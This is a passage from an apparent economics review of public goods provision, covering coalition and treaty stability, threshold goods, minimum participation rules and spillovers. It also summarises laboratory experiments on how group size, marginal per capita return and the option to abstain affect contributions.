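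If the good reaches everyone, a coalition of two is stable. A third person would get 0.8 by joining and 1.2 by staying out. If one of the two members left, the other would lose 0.4 by contributing alone and would stop, so the leaver would end up with 0 instead of 0.2. Larger coalitions are unstable because the remaining members would keep contributing after one left. A member who leaves a coalition of three goes from 0.8 to 1.2.

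If the members can exclude outsiders, anyone who stays out gets nothing, so all five join and net 2 each. All five also join if the members divide the good, because each member then nets 2 whatever the coalition's size. So in this example, the coalition stays small because of spillover, not because congestion is absent.

Partial exclusion can be enough to make everyone join. If outsiders receive a share s of the benefit, everyone joins when s is below 0.67, and only a coalition of two is stable when s is above 0.83. Between these values, coalitions of two and of five are both stable, and which one forms depends on what people expect others to do.

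When the good reaches everyone and the population changes, congestion affects how large a coalition must be. With ten people, two members are still enough if the good is undivided. If all ten divide it, the return falls to 0.3, and a coalition needs four members before any of them gains.

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, prove the general result for the linear game. In their model, volunteers can set up an organisation that punishes members who fail to contribute. It takes effect only if every volunteer approves, and the members split its running cost, c. With an MPCR of a, a coalition of k members who contribute 1 each comes out ahead if

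a × k − 1 − c/k > 0

The smallest k that satisfies this condition is the only size at which every player has a single best choice at each stage. In the running example, that size is two if the organisation costs nothing. If it costs 0.5, two members would lose 0.05 each, so the coalition needs three.

Kosfeld and colleagues also show that larger coalitions can form if volunteers turn down any smaller one. If the five players will accept only full membership, a person who stays out gets 0, and all five join. This threat is weak because four volunteers would have to refuse a gain of 1.4 each to carry it out. People may be more willing to do so than the theory suggests, since most of the organisations that formed in the study's laboratory groups included everyone.

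The stability test also assumes that a member who leaves expects the others to stay. A member who looks further ahead would see that if one person leaves a coalition of four, the remaining three are unstable and will shrink to two. The first to leave then gets 1.2 instead of 1.4, so a coalition of four can hold. A coalition of five still cannot, because the other four would stay together and anyone who left would get 2.4.

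### Goods that need a fixed number of contributors

Some goods are either provided in full or not at all. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, analysed the case in which each person can make one fixed contribution and the good is provided only if enough people contribute.

Suppose five villagers can build a bridge if at least three of them pay 1 each, and the bridge is worth 3 to every villager. If exactly three pay, each payer nets 2 and each of the other two gets 3. No payer gains by withdrawing, since the village would lose the bridge, and neither of the others gains by paying, since the bridge is already funded. Palfrey and Rosenthal find that having the efficient number of contributors is always an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own choice. But if nobody else pays, a villager has no reason to pay either,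 because one payment can't build the bridge.

A refund when the project falls short removes the risk of paying for nothing. Every equilibrium in which each person definitely pays or definitely doesn't remains an equilibrium with the refund, and new ones can appear. For example, one villager might pay, get the money back because the project falls short, and have no reason to change.

The refund does more when the villagers cannot agree on who should pay and each decides at random. Without it, the bridge example has equilibria in which each villager pays with a probability of 38 or 62 per cent, and the bridge is built 28 or 72 per cent of the time respectively. With it, each villager pays with a probability of 67 per cent, and the bridge is built 79 per cent of the time. Palfrey and Rosenthal show that a refund generally raises the expected number of contributors in such equilibria, though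 they disappear as the number of players grows large.

### Goods of variable size

A group can vary how much of most goods it provides, so when somebody drops out, the remaining contributors can manage with a little less. Economists had designed mechanisms, or rules for choosing the amount of a good and charging people for it, that lead self-interested people to provide the ideal amount, but these designs assumed that everyone takes part. Saijo and Yamato (1999), in *A voluntary participation game with a non-excludable public good*, added an earlier stage in which each person decides whether to take part. Those who decline pay nothing and still enjoy the good. They found that full participation is often not an equilibrium.

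Saijo and Yamato's later paper, *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms* (2008), gives a two-person example. The first person starts with 3 units of money and the second with 4. If y is the amount of the good, the first person's satisfaction is the money left plus 2 × ln y, and the second person's is the money left plus 3 × ln y. If both take part, the mechanism provides 5 units of the good and charges them 2 and 3 units of money respectively, so the first person's satisfaction is about 4.2. If the first person stays out, they keep all 3 units of money and still enjoy the 3 units of the good that the other provides, which raises their satisfaction to about 5.2. The second person also does better by staying out, with about 6.1 against 5.8.

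The incentive to stay out grows with the size of the group. Suppose that n identical people each put a weight of β on ln y, where y is the amount of the good, and the mechanism therefore charges each participant β. One person who stays out saves β and loses β × ln(n/(n − 1)) because less of the good is provided. That loss is 0.69 × β in a group of two, 0.22 × β in a group of five and 0.11 × β in a group of ten. Participants gain by leaving until only one remains, who provides 1/n of the ideal amount.

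Participation can be slightly higher when people differ. With this family of preferences, a person always takes part if their weight on the good is more than 1.72 times everyone else's combined. With other preferences, small groups can sometimes secure full participation, but they lose it as the population grows. Saijo and Yamato take this as support for Olson's claim about large groups, even though the good is not divided among its users.

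The result depends on how many others people expect to refuse if they do. Mechanism designers had often required only that people prefer full participation to having no good at all, as if one refusal would make everyone else refuse. Saijo and Yamato calculated how many further refusals a person must expect before taking part becomes worthwhile. If everyone is identical, the number is at least six of the other nine in a group of ten, and at least 632 of the other 999 in a group of 1,000.

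Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) contrast these two lines of work and note that efficient equilibria exist for goods that a group provides either in full or not at all. The villagers can't build two thirds of a bridge, so if it takes three of them to pay for it, each is indispensable. But Saijo and Yamato report that Dixit and Olson (2000) studied participation in providing such a good and found that very small transaction costs could upset the efficient equilibrium.

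### Treaties between countries

No outside authority can force a country to join a treaty or stay in it. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) applies the two stability conditions to treaties and concludes that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) gives an example from Barrett's work in which ten identical countries each gain 10 from every unit of pollution abated, and abating q units costs a country q²/8.

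A country acting alone abates 40 units, the point at which the next unit costs as much as it is worth to that country. Signatories also count the benefit to each other, so two signatories abate 80 units each and three abate 120 each.

| Signatories | Each signatory abates | Each signatory nets | Each non-signatory nets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
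| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A third country nets 4,600 whether it signs or not, and FAO assumes that it signs. A fourth country's net benefit would fall from 6,200 to 5,600 if it signed, so only three countries join the treaty.

Suppose a fourth country signs the treaty and then leaves. It cuts its abatement from 160 to 40 units and saves 3,000. The other three each respond by cutting theirs from 160 to 120. Total abatement falls by 240 units, which reduces the leaver's benefit by 2,400, so it still gains 600. The others' response is too small a punishment to keep it in the treaty. With these costs and benefits, the treaty has three members no matter how many countries share the problem.

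Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, a stable treaty can include anywhere from no countries to all of them. But FAO reports that when many countries are involved, large treaties form only if they achieve little more than the countries would have achieved separately.

Countries that interact repeatedly can punish violations more harshly. If they threaten to stop cooperating for good after any violation, any number of them can sustain full cooperation, provided they value next year's benefits at least half as much as this year's. But the threat is hard to believe, because after a violation they would all gain by forgiving it and starting again. Once FAO allows only punishments that the countries would not want to renegotiate, the trade-off between the number of cooperating countries and the gains from cooperation returns. In one set of examples, up to 102 countries can sustain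 full cooperation when the gains from it are 0.21 on a common scale, but only 67 when the gains are 0.49.

A less demanding treaty may attract more members. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, found that membership can be large and increase over time if signatories cooperate only partially. In the ten-country example, if signatories give each other's benefits a quarter of the weight they give their own, nine countries can form a stable treaty. Each abates 120 units, the same as each member of the three-country treaty. Total net benefits rise from 57,200 to 95,600, which is still less than half the total under full cooperation.

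### Minimum participation and penalties

Many treaties take effect only after enough countries have ratified them. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed at least 55 parties accounting for at least 55 per cent of 1990 emissions. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, analyse such rules in the linear public goods game. If the minimum is large enough for the members to profit, either exactly that many people join or nobody does.

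With a minimum of five members in the running example, a person who stays out gets 0 instead of 2.4, while joining yields 2. This makes every member as indispensable as the three payers for the bridge. The rule works only if people believe that the group will stick to it, since four signatories would gain by going ahead without the fifth. With a minimum of four, four people net 1.4 each and the fifth gets 2.4. A lower minimum did not produce more agreements in Gerber and colleagues' laboratory groups.

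Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, explain why countries that do not intend to sign may still agree to a minimum number of signatories. In the running example, an outsider gets 1.2 if there is no rule and a coalition of two forms, but 2.4 if the rule requires four members. Someone who expects to be the outsider therefore prefers a minimum of four to no minimum, and even to a minimum of five, which would give everyone 2. Someone equally likely to end up in any role prefers five, because a minimum of four gives only 1.6 on average.

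Penalties on non-members reduce the reward for staying out. In the running example, when the good reaches everyone, a member saves 0.4 by leaving a coalition that continues without them, whatever its size. Once two have joined, any penalty above 0.4 therefore makes the other three join.

Penalties are less useful if they also hurt the countries that impose them. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 per outsider and the members bear half of it. A coalition of two facing three outsiders would lose 0.75 in total, nearly twice the 0.4 it gains from the project. Punishing a single holdout would lose the members only 0.25, so the threat is hardest to carry out for a small coalition that still has many outsiders to recruit. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) compares sanctions on non-members with benefits reserved for members in a model of climate coalitions. Sanctions did less to enlarge the coalition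 and reduce emissions when members bore half of the losses they imposed.

### Towns that share public goods with their neighbours

People can also get a community's public good by moving there or living next door. *Dynamics of voting strategies and public good funding* (Engle and Morsky, 2026) models 100 places on a grid whose residents vote on a public good. One party funds it and the other does not, and a place's funding equals the funding party's share of the vote. Some voters always support their party, some side with the local majority, and "gridlockers" vote to keep the result close. People copy contented voters in the same place and tend to move to places where they would be better off.

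Residents benefit partly from their own place's funding and partly from the average funding of the four neighbouring places. Spillover is the weight on the neighbours' average. Suppose 80 per cent of voters in one town support funding, and 30 per cent do in every other place.

| Weight on neighbours' funding | Benefit in the well-funded town | Benefit in the town next door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
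| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

At a weight of 0.8, a town's own funding counts as much as each neighbour's, and living in the well-funded town brings no advantage. At a weight of 1, living next door to it is better.

In simulations without spillover, people who moved only for the public good crowded into well-funded places. Spillover evened out the populations, and poorly funded places came to depend on well-funded neighbours. Raising the weight from 0.8 to 1 also increased the share of gridlockers and reduced the share of committed supporters of funding. It made little difference when people cared equally about living among voters like themselves.

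Engle and Morsky's model leaves out congestion, so newcomers to a well-funded town do not reduce anyone's benefit, though their votes can reduce funding. Residents also pay no tax for the good, so free-riding here means enjoying a neighbouring town's good without voting for one at home. Real towns face both crowding and free-riding, and Engle and Morsky cite Albert Solé-Ollé's 2006 study of Spanish local governments, which found crowding as well as beneficial spillovers.

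### Who pays for a connected good

The value of a contribution can also depend on which other contributions it connects. *Who Pays for a Connected Public Good?* (Angulo, 2026) gives the example of local organisations that run emergency radio relays after an earthquake. Everyone, including those who run no relay, benefits in proportion to the size of the largest set of working relays that can reach one another. Only the operators of working relays pay, and they split a fixed running cost.

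An operator will pay no more than the benefit they would lose by switching off. Take eight relays, with a benefit to each person of 1 per connected relay. If the relays form a ring, switching off any one leaves the other seven connected. Each operator will therefore pay up to 1, and together they can cover a cost of 8. If the relays form a line, switching off one at the end costs 1 unit, the next one costs 2, and either of the two in the middle costs 4, because the line breaks. Together the operators can cover

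1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 20

Angulo proves that, for five or more relays, the line can cover a higher cost than any other connected network. The line is also the most fragile. After one random withdrawal, it keeps 5.5 relays connected on average, compared with 7 for the ring.

The network also determines who has to pay. If the cost is 8, every operator in the ring must pay 1, while the line can excuse any one operator from paying. If eight relays form a star, the hub will pay up to 7 and the other seven up to 1 each, so the hub must contribute once the cost exceeds 7. Some volunteer groups may not want to charge certain operators more on the grounds that their departure would do more damage. In that case, the line can cover a cost of only 8, like the ring.

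Even in the line, the operators won't cover every worthwhile cost. If the eight operators are the only beneficiaries, the service is worth 8 × 8 = 64 to them, but they will pay at most 20. When an operator in the middle switches off, the group loses 4 × 8 = 32, but the operator loses only 4. As the line grows, the share of the total benefit that the operators will pay falls towards one quarter. Angulo suggests charging beneficiaries who don't run a relay, excluding them from part of the service, finding an outside subsidy or collecting payments from operators who leave.

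These figures are upper limits, not predictions. If no relay is working and the cost exceeds 1, nobody has a reason to switch one on alone. Angulo also assumes that the group commits in advance to what each person would pay under every possible membership. A group that wants to stay small has to charge newcomers enough to deter them, and it may be tempted to renegotiate that charge once somebody has joined.

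## Experiments with fixed groups: group size against return per person

In a laboratory, an experimenter can fix a group's membership and decide exactly what each contribution returns. This makes it possible to separate the effect of group size from that of congestion, which usually occur together because each member of a larger group may get less from a contribution. The experimenter can hold the marginal per capita return (MPCR) constant as the group grows to study group size alone, or let it fall as more members divide a fixed return to study congestion.

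Players who care only about their own earnings contribute nothing in either case, as long as the MPCR is below 1. Chamberlin's income effect does not arise in these games, because every unit of the good has the same value. Any difference between groups must therefore come from other motives, mistakes or what people expect of one another.

### Four people or ten

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of 4 and 10 at marginal per capita returns (MPCRs) of 0.30 and 0.75. Each group played ten rounds for cash in a single session. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, used the original data to calculate the average share of tokens that people contributed.

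| | MPCR 0.30 | MPCR 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Group of 4 | 13% | 50% |
| Group of 10 | 29% | 46% |

The columns show the effect of a larger group when the good is undivided. People in groups of ten contributed more than people in groups of four at the low MPCR and about the same at the high one. Isaac and Walker found no statistical support for an effect of group size alone, but Nosenzo and colleagues found the increase at an MPCR of 0.30 significant. Neither analysis suggests that larger groups reduce contributions.

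The effect of congestion shows in the comparison between four people with a return of 0.75 each and ten people with a return of 0.30 each. A token yields 3 in total in both groups, so this is the divided good of the running example (g = 1). From the smaller group to the larger, contributions fell from 50 to 29 per cent of the endowment, and average earnings per round fell from 2 times the endowment to about 1.6 times. The ten people still contributed more tokens in total than the four did.

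Isaac and Walker concluded that larger groups do worse when growth lowers the marginal return, as crowding does.

### Groups of forty and a hundred

Ten people are not a large group, so Isaac and colleagues ran 87 further experiments with 1,908 subjects in groups of up to 100. Everyone received 50 tokens in each of ten rounds. Most were students on economics courses who logged in for a few minutes every few days and earned up to 3 extra points on a 100-point course grade instead of cash. The average contributions, again as Nosenzo and colleagues calculate them, were as follows.

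| Group size | MPCR 0.30 | MPCR 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 43% |
| 10 | 26% | 44% |
| 40 | 44% | 39% |
| 100 | 40% | 38% |

At an MPCR of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75, group size made no discernible difference. The MPCR also seemed not to matter in the large groups, since groups of 40 gave about as much at 0.30 as at 0.75. It mattered again when Isaac and colleagues cut it to 0.03, and contributions in groups of 40 decayed to the low levels of groups of 4 at 0.30.

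Some of the free-riding in these experiments came from absent subjects, because the software counted a missed decision as a contribution of zero. Subjects in groups of 100 missed 35 to 45 per cent of the later decisions. Those in groups of four with the low MPCR missed up to 60 per cent, so part of the difference in contributions between small and large groups reflects attendance. To check whether the grade points and the long gaps between rounds had produced the result, Isaac and colleagues ran three groups of 40 for cash in a single session, with subjects in Indiana and Arizona playing simultaneously. These groups contributed even more than the students who played for grades.

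Isaac and colleagues suggest that people contribute now in the hope that others will follow, which could explain why people give more in larger groups. Someone who gives one token at an MPCR of 0.30 loses 0.70, and breaks even if the others together give 2.33 tokens. That is an average of 0.78 tokens from each of the others in a group of four, but only 0.02 in a group of 100. In a group of 40 at an MPCR of 0.03, each of the others would have to give an average of 0.83 tokens, which fits the collapse of contributions in those groups.

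People who think this way should also give more when more rounds remain, and subjects did. In two groups of ten who played 40 rounds, contributions started at 57.5 per cent and did not fall to 6.8 per cent until the last round. In a group that played 60 rounds, they were still at 19.2 per cent at the end. The idea cannot explain why anyone gives in the last round, when there is nobody left to influence, and it is hard to believe that someone in a group of 100 expects the others to notice a few extra tokens.

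Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016), in *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, recruited 1,110 people from the general population rather than from a university. The participants played over the internet in groups of 10, 40 and 100 at an MPCR of 0.30. Larger groups again did better, but the effect was small. A tenfold increase in group size raised efficiency by 10 per cent and a fourfold increase by 6 per cent. The gain came from contributors giving more, and it emerged as the game was repeated. The share of free riders stayed the same, although people in larger groups expected more free riders, as Gächter and Marino Fages (2023) point out in *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size*.

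### Where numbers do hurt

Two people can maintain an understanding more easily than eight, and experiments with prisoner's dilemmas and competing firms had often found less cooperation as the number of players rose. Nearly all the public goods experiments had started with groups of four. Nosenzo and colleagues suspected that these experiments had missed the range in which adding players reduces cooperation most, and ran the game with 364 students in Nottingham in fixed groups of 2, 3, 4 and 8. They could not test pairs or threes at the low MPCR, because with fewer than four people a token that returns 0.30 to each member is worth less to the group than a token kept.

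| Group size | MPCR 0.30 | MPCR 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 72% |
| 3 | – | 55% |
| 4 | 11% | 65% |
| 8 | 23% | 49% |

At the low MPCR, groups of eight contributed twice as much as groups of four, in line with the earlier work. At the high MPCR, pairs contributed most and groups of eight least. The decline was uneven, since groups of four contributed more than groups of three. The clearest statistical difference was between pairs and groups of eight.

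All the groups with the high MPCR contributed between 71 and 77 per cent in the first round. Pairs then held steady until the last round, while contributions fell in the larger groups, fastest in groups of eight. At the low MPCR, larger groups contributed more than smaller ones from the first round, and contributions declined at about the same rate in both.

Nosenzo and colleagues discuss the "bad apple" explanation for the decline in contributions. Many people will cooperate only while the others do, so one determined free rider can cause a whole group's contributions to fall. If a quarter of all people were such free riders, 56 per cent of pairs would contain none, compared with 32 per cent of groups of four and 10 per cent of groups of eight. But a token does more good in a larger group, which may appeal to people who care about the others' earnings. Nosenzo and colleagues suggest that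 this appeal shows mainly where contributions start low and have room to rise, and the effect of free riders mainly where contributions start high and have further to fall. They proposed this after seeing the results. They had expected group size to determine which effect was stronger, but found the negative effect even between groups of four and eight.

### Returns of a few cents

An MPCR of 0.30 is high for a group of 100. Olson's argument concerned groups in which one person's contribution makes no perceptible difference, and Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues tested it in *Public good provision by large groups* (2019) with MPCRs as low as 0.02. They linked four German laboratories over the internet so that 100 people could play at once, with a live, silent video feed to show that the others were real. Each person had 120 cents per round for ten rounds. Groups of eight contributed 26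 per cent of their money when they sat in one laboratory and 27 per cent when they were spread across four, so the link itself did not reduce contributions.

Even with an MPCR of 0.02, groups of 60 and 100 contributed 26 and 32 per cent of their money in the first round. Over all ten rounds they averaged 11 and 13 per cent, and by the tenth round both were below 4 per cent. Doubling the MPCR to 0.04 nearly doubled the averages, to 20 and 23 per cent. Increasing the group from 60 to 100 people raised them by only two or three points.

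Weimann and colleagues conclude that large groups with a tiny MPCR can provide a public good in the same way as small groups with a high MPCR. This fairly describes the pattern, since contributions start well above zero and decay in both. But their comparison favors large groups more than it appears to. They match 100 people at an MPCR of 0.04 with eight people at 0.25, so a contributed euro yields 4 euros in total in the large group and only 2 in the small one. At an MPCR of 0.02, where the total is also 2 euros, people in groups of 100 contributed half as much as people in groups of eight.

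They explain the results by how visible the gains from cooperation are. A contribution benefits the group only if the MPCR exceeds 1/N, and the further above 1/N it lies, they argue, the more obvious it is that everyone gains when everyone gives. Their measure is the distance

d = MPCR − 1/N

The distance is 0.01 both for 20 people with an MPCR of 0.06 and for 100 people with an MPCR of 0.02. These groups contributed 12 and 13 per cent respectively, although the first MPCR is three times the second. Weimann and colleagues thought of the measure after their first experiments, then tested it with eight new combinations of size and MPCR, for a total of 5,160 subjects.

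As a group grows, the distance d rises if the good is undivided and falls if the group divides it. In the running example, d is 0.4 for five people. With ten people and an undivided good, d rises to 0.5, and it can never exceed 0.6 however large the group. If ten people divide the good, d falls to 0.2. The measure therefore predicts that a larger group alone raises contributions a little, mostly when the MPCR is close to 1/N, and that congestion lowers them. This accounts for much of what Isaac and Walker found. Going from four to ten people quadruples d at the low MPCR, from 0.05 to 0.20, but raises it by only 30% at the high one, from 0.50 to 0.65.

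This explanation fits other results less well. At an MPCR of 0.75, d is larger for groups of eight than for pairs, yet Nosenzo's groups of eight contributed less. The curve that best fits the German data turns downwards once d passes about 0.09, and at d = 0.5, the value for four people with an MPCR of 0.75, it gives negative contributions. Nobody measured visibility itself, so the subjects may have been responding to something else that varies with d.

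### How much does dividing the good matter?

Two rival measures are the total return on a token, N × MPCR, and the share of the group that has to contribute before the contributors break even, which is 1 divided by that total. If either measure alone determined contributions, congestion would not matter, and people would give the same share of their money whether 4 or 40 of them divided a fixed return. Weimann and colleagues compared models across twelve regressions, and models with d fitted best in ten and models with the break-even share in two.

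A more direct check is to compare groups that had the same total return but divided it among different numbers of people. The experimenters chose most of these combinations for other reasons.

| Total return per token | Smaller group | Contributed | Larger group | Contributed | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 people, MPCR 0.75 | 50% | 10 people, MPCR 0.30 | 29% | Isaac and Walker |
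| 3 | 4 people, MPCR 0.75 | 43% | 10 people, MPCR 0.30 | 26% | Isaac and colleagues |
| 2 | 8 people, MPCR 0.25 | 27% | 100 people, MPCR 0.02 | 13% | Weimann and colleagues |
| 1.2 | 20 people, MPCR 0.06 | 12% | 60 people, MPCR 0.02 | 11% | Weimann and colleagues |
| 2.4 | 40 people, MPCR 0.06 | 19% | 60 people, MPCR 0.04 | 20% | Weimann and colleagues |
| 3.6 | 30 people, MPCR 0.12 | 26% | 60 people, MPCR 0.06 | 26% | Weimann and colleagues |
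| 30 | 40 people, MPCR 0.75 | 39% | 100 people, MPCR 0.30 | 40% | Isaac and colleagues |

Where the smaller group had four or eight members, dividing the return among more people cut contributions by between two fifths and a half. Where the smaller group had 20 or more, contributions hardly changed. Congestion seems to reduce contributions mainly when groups are small enough that people still get a noticeable return from their own contributions. It still has some effect in large groups. In the German experiments, groups of 30 with a total return of 1.8 contributed 20 per cent, while groups of 100 with a slightly higher total return contributed 13 per cent.

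### A public good against a common-pool resource

In the linear game, congestion affects players only by lowering the MPCR, so four people with an MPCR of 0.75 face the same decision whether or not the good is divided among them. Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud (2006), in *The Role of Rivalry*, compared two games that differ in structure, a public good and a common-pool resource. They argue that researchers often treat the two alike and that the degree of rivalry distinguishes them.

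Both games are quadratic, meaning that returns diminish as the total rises, and both have the same best outcome for the group. Their equilibria differ, but each lies between doing nothing and doing everything. For example, suppose five people fish a lake, and each hour nets 60 − X when they fish X hours in total. The group does best at 30 hours, or 6 each, which nets each person 180. But someone who adds an hour keeps the whole catch from it and bears only part of the fall in everyone's catch. In equilibrium each person therefore fishes 10 hours, the total is 50, and each nets 100.

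Now the same five people build a shared good, working X hours in total. An hour costs the worker 10, and everyone receives a benefit of (70X − X²)/5. The group again does best at 30 hours, when each person nets 180. But each worker bears the whole cost of an extra hour and receives only a fifth of the benefit it adds, so work stops at a total of 10 hours, where each again nets 100 if they share the work equally. Each person loses 80 relative to the group's best outcome, as on the lake, but here the loss comes from too little work rather than too much.

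In the experiment reported in the preprint by Maier-Rigaud and Apesteguia (2004), participants clearly perceived the difference in rivalry. In both games they began fairly close to the best outcome for the group and then moved towards the equilibrium of the game they were in. Rivalry thus affected final behaviour more than initial behaviour.

In linear experiments where the equilibrium is to give nothing, every mistake is a contribution, so some of what looks like generosity may be confusion. When the equilibrium lies in the middle, people can err on either side of it, so a group that settles there is better evidence that people respond to the incentives.

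### When people decide only once

All these experiments involved repeated rounds. In *No response to changes in marginal incentives in one-shot public good experiments*, Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2023) had people in groups of four decide only once. One treatment had an MPCR of 0.4 and another had 0.8. A third kept the MPCR at 0.8 but halved the endowment, so the most a person could earn from full cooperation was the same as at 0.4. Struwe and colleagues ran all three treatments on the recruitment platform Prolific, and with students in Innsbruck both online and in the laboratory.

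| | MPCR 0.4 | MPCR 0.8 | MPCR 0.8, half the endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Students online | 42% | 42% | 50% |
| Students in the laboratory | 45% | 41% | 48% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, in any sample or in all 716 people together. The pooled sample was large enough to detect a gap of about 8 percentage points. Earlier experiments had found gaps of 17 to 30 points between low and high MPCRs in the first round, before anyone knew how the others would behave. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because Struwe and colleagues required everyone to answer the comprehension questions correctly before proceeding, and people who expected more from the others gave more. There was also no firm sign of an effect among a further 236 people, who contributed before stating what they expected of others.

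This result may be due to the lack of later rounds. Isaac and colleagues' idea that people contribute to encourage others predicts it, since people who decide only once have no later decisions to influence. The idea would also explain why even the first round of a repeated game differs from a single decision, because the players know that more rounds will follow.

Gächter and Marino Fages nonetheless found an effect of the MPCR in one-shot games, also on Prolific. They first asked 936 people how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others, then had them make one ordinary decision and state how much they expected the others to give. The groups had 3 or 9 members and the MPCR was 0.4 or 0.8. Group size made no difference to contributions. People gave more at the higher MPCR because they expected the others to give more, while their willingness to match others hardly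 varied between the games.

The two teams disagree about why their results differ. Gächter and Marino Fages attribute the difference to procedure. Struwe and colleagues say that participants in Gächter and Marino Fages's experiment had already considered a menu of MPCRs, which could draw attention to the difference in MPCR. In the version that Gächter and Marino Fages published in November 2023, each participant saw only one combination of group size and MPCR. However, participants had thought through how they would respond to every level of cooperation before deciding, which may have led them to consider how the MPCR would affect other people's choices.

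Both results suggest that contributions depend largely on what people expect others to give. In Struwe and colleagues' experiment, people predicted similar contributions at both MPCRs and gave similar amounts. If the MPCR affects contributions through expectations, the older finding that crowding lowers contributions holds for groups that meet repeatedly, where people have reason to think about how the others will respond. It is a weaker guide to how strangers respond to a single appeal.

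Gächter and Marino Fages also tested the divided good in a second study with 1,200 people. Groups of 3 had MPCRs of 0.4 and 0.8 and groups of 30 had 0.04 and 0.08, so a token yielded 1.2 or 2.4 in total at either size. Contributions again did not rise with group size, and the study reports no separate drop in contributions from dividing the return among ten times as many people. People's expectations of others mattered more in the larger groups, so someone in a group of 30 who expects little from the rest has more reason to hold back than someone in a group of 3 with the same expectation.

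## Experiments in which people may enter, leave or stay out

When subjects can refuse to join a project, the experimenter has to decide what they get if they refuse. In most experiments, those who refuse earn a fixed payment and receive none of the group's benefit. Such an experiment can test the abstention cycle only if the participants divide the good among themselves. In a few experiments, those who refuse still receive the full benefit, and the results are relevant to the theory of coalitions instead.

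### The abstention cycle in the laboratory

Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003), in *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*, tested the cycle with 280 biology students in 20 groups of 14. In each round a computer invited six members of a group. Each could stay out and take €1.25, or join and then contribute either €1.25 or nothing, without knowing how many others had joined. Contributions were multiplied by 3.6 and divided among the participants, with nothing for abstainers. Each euro contributed therefore returned 60 cents to the contributor with six participants, €1.20 with three and €1.80 with two. Anyone who joined alone counted as an abstainer. These are the rules of Hauert and colleagues' model, with N = 6, r = 3.6 and σ = 1.

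For the first seven rounds, Semmann and colleagues showed the students invented results in which one of the three choices was the most common. In round eight, most students abstained if free-riding had seemed most common, contributed if abstaining had, and took a free ride if contributing had. The groups then played 50 rounds with real results. When the most common choice changed from one round to the next, it changed in the predicted direction significantly more often than in the opposite direction.

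The shares of the three choices were close to the model's balance point. The model predicts that 42 per cent of people stay out of the project, but only 33 per cent of the students did. Among those who joined, 43 per cent contributed, against a predicted 38 per cent. Free riders averaged €1.46 a round and contributors €1.32, whereas the model predicts that everyone earns the abstainer's €1.25 in the long run. The 14-cent gap matches the formula for the average gain from free-riding when a third of the population abstains. If the students had cared only about money, they would have drifted towards free-riding until more of them left, so some probably contributed for other reasons.

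The experiment is good evidence for the order of the cycle but weaker evidence that the option to abstain raises contributions. Every group had that option, so Semmann and colleagues could only compare their results with the usual decline in compulsory games.

### Leaving as a threat

*Voluntary participation and cooperation in a collective-good game* (Boun My and Chalvignac, 2010) included a compulsory game for comparison. Subjects in Strasbourg played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five, with 10 tokens each per round. The marginal per capita return (MPCR) was 0.75 however many people joined, so the good was non-congestible, and abstainers received none of it. Abstaining paid 11 tokens in one version and 16 in another, while participants earned 10 each if nobody contributed.

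| | No exit | Exit pays 11 | Exit pays 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices to stay out | – | 3.5% | 16% |
| Average contribution, counting all five people | 43% | 33% | 35% |
| Change in contributions from rounds 4–10 to rounds 11–17 | −14% | −18% | −4% |

The option to leave did not raise average contributions. They were lower, but the differences were not statistically significant. The higher exit payment slowed the decline in contributions, and among people who chose to join, contributions rose by 3 per cent between the two periods. Even this result is tentative, because the difference from the compulsory game had a p-value of 0.08.

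Because the good was not divided among those who joined, each token contributed cost its owner a quarter of a token whether two people joined or five. Any recovery must therefore have come from something other than the abstention cycle. In about a third of the groups whose members could leave for a payment of 16 tokens, Boun My and Chalvignac saw some of the higher contributors leave. Those who remained then found the project worth less than the exit payment. They either left too or contributed more, and the people who had gone came back. An exit payment of 11 tokens was too low to make leaving a credible threat.

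The option to stay out could encourage cooperation in two ways. Cooperative people might be more willing to join, and so meet one another inside the project, or the prospect that a partner will leave might discourage free-riding. In *Entry or Exit?*, Nosenzo and Tufano (2015) tested these effects separately in a game that pairs of strangers played once. Each person had 20 tokens. A token was worth 3 points if kept and 2 points to each of the two players if contributed, so full cooperation gave each player 80 points and mutual free-riding gave each 60.

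In the entry version, people chose between playing and taking 61 points before the game began. In the exit version, they contributed, saw what their partner had given, and could then withdraw. In both versions, if either player refused, the project was cancelled and both received 61 points. This rule is harsher than the one in the optional game of Hauert and colleagues, where the others carry on without the abstainer.

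People contributed 22 per cent of their tokens when they had to play, 22 per cent in the entry version and 47 per cent in the exit version. Raising the entry version's outside payment to 70 points led half of the subjects to stay out, but those who played still contributed 22 per cent. Cooperative people, whom Nosenzo and Tufano had identified with an earlier game, thought on average that 48 per cent of the others were cooperators, whereas free riders thought 31 per cent were. But this optimism had little effect on who joined, and willingness to take risks mattered more.

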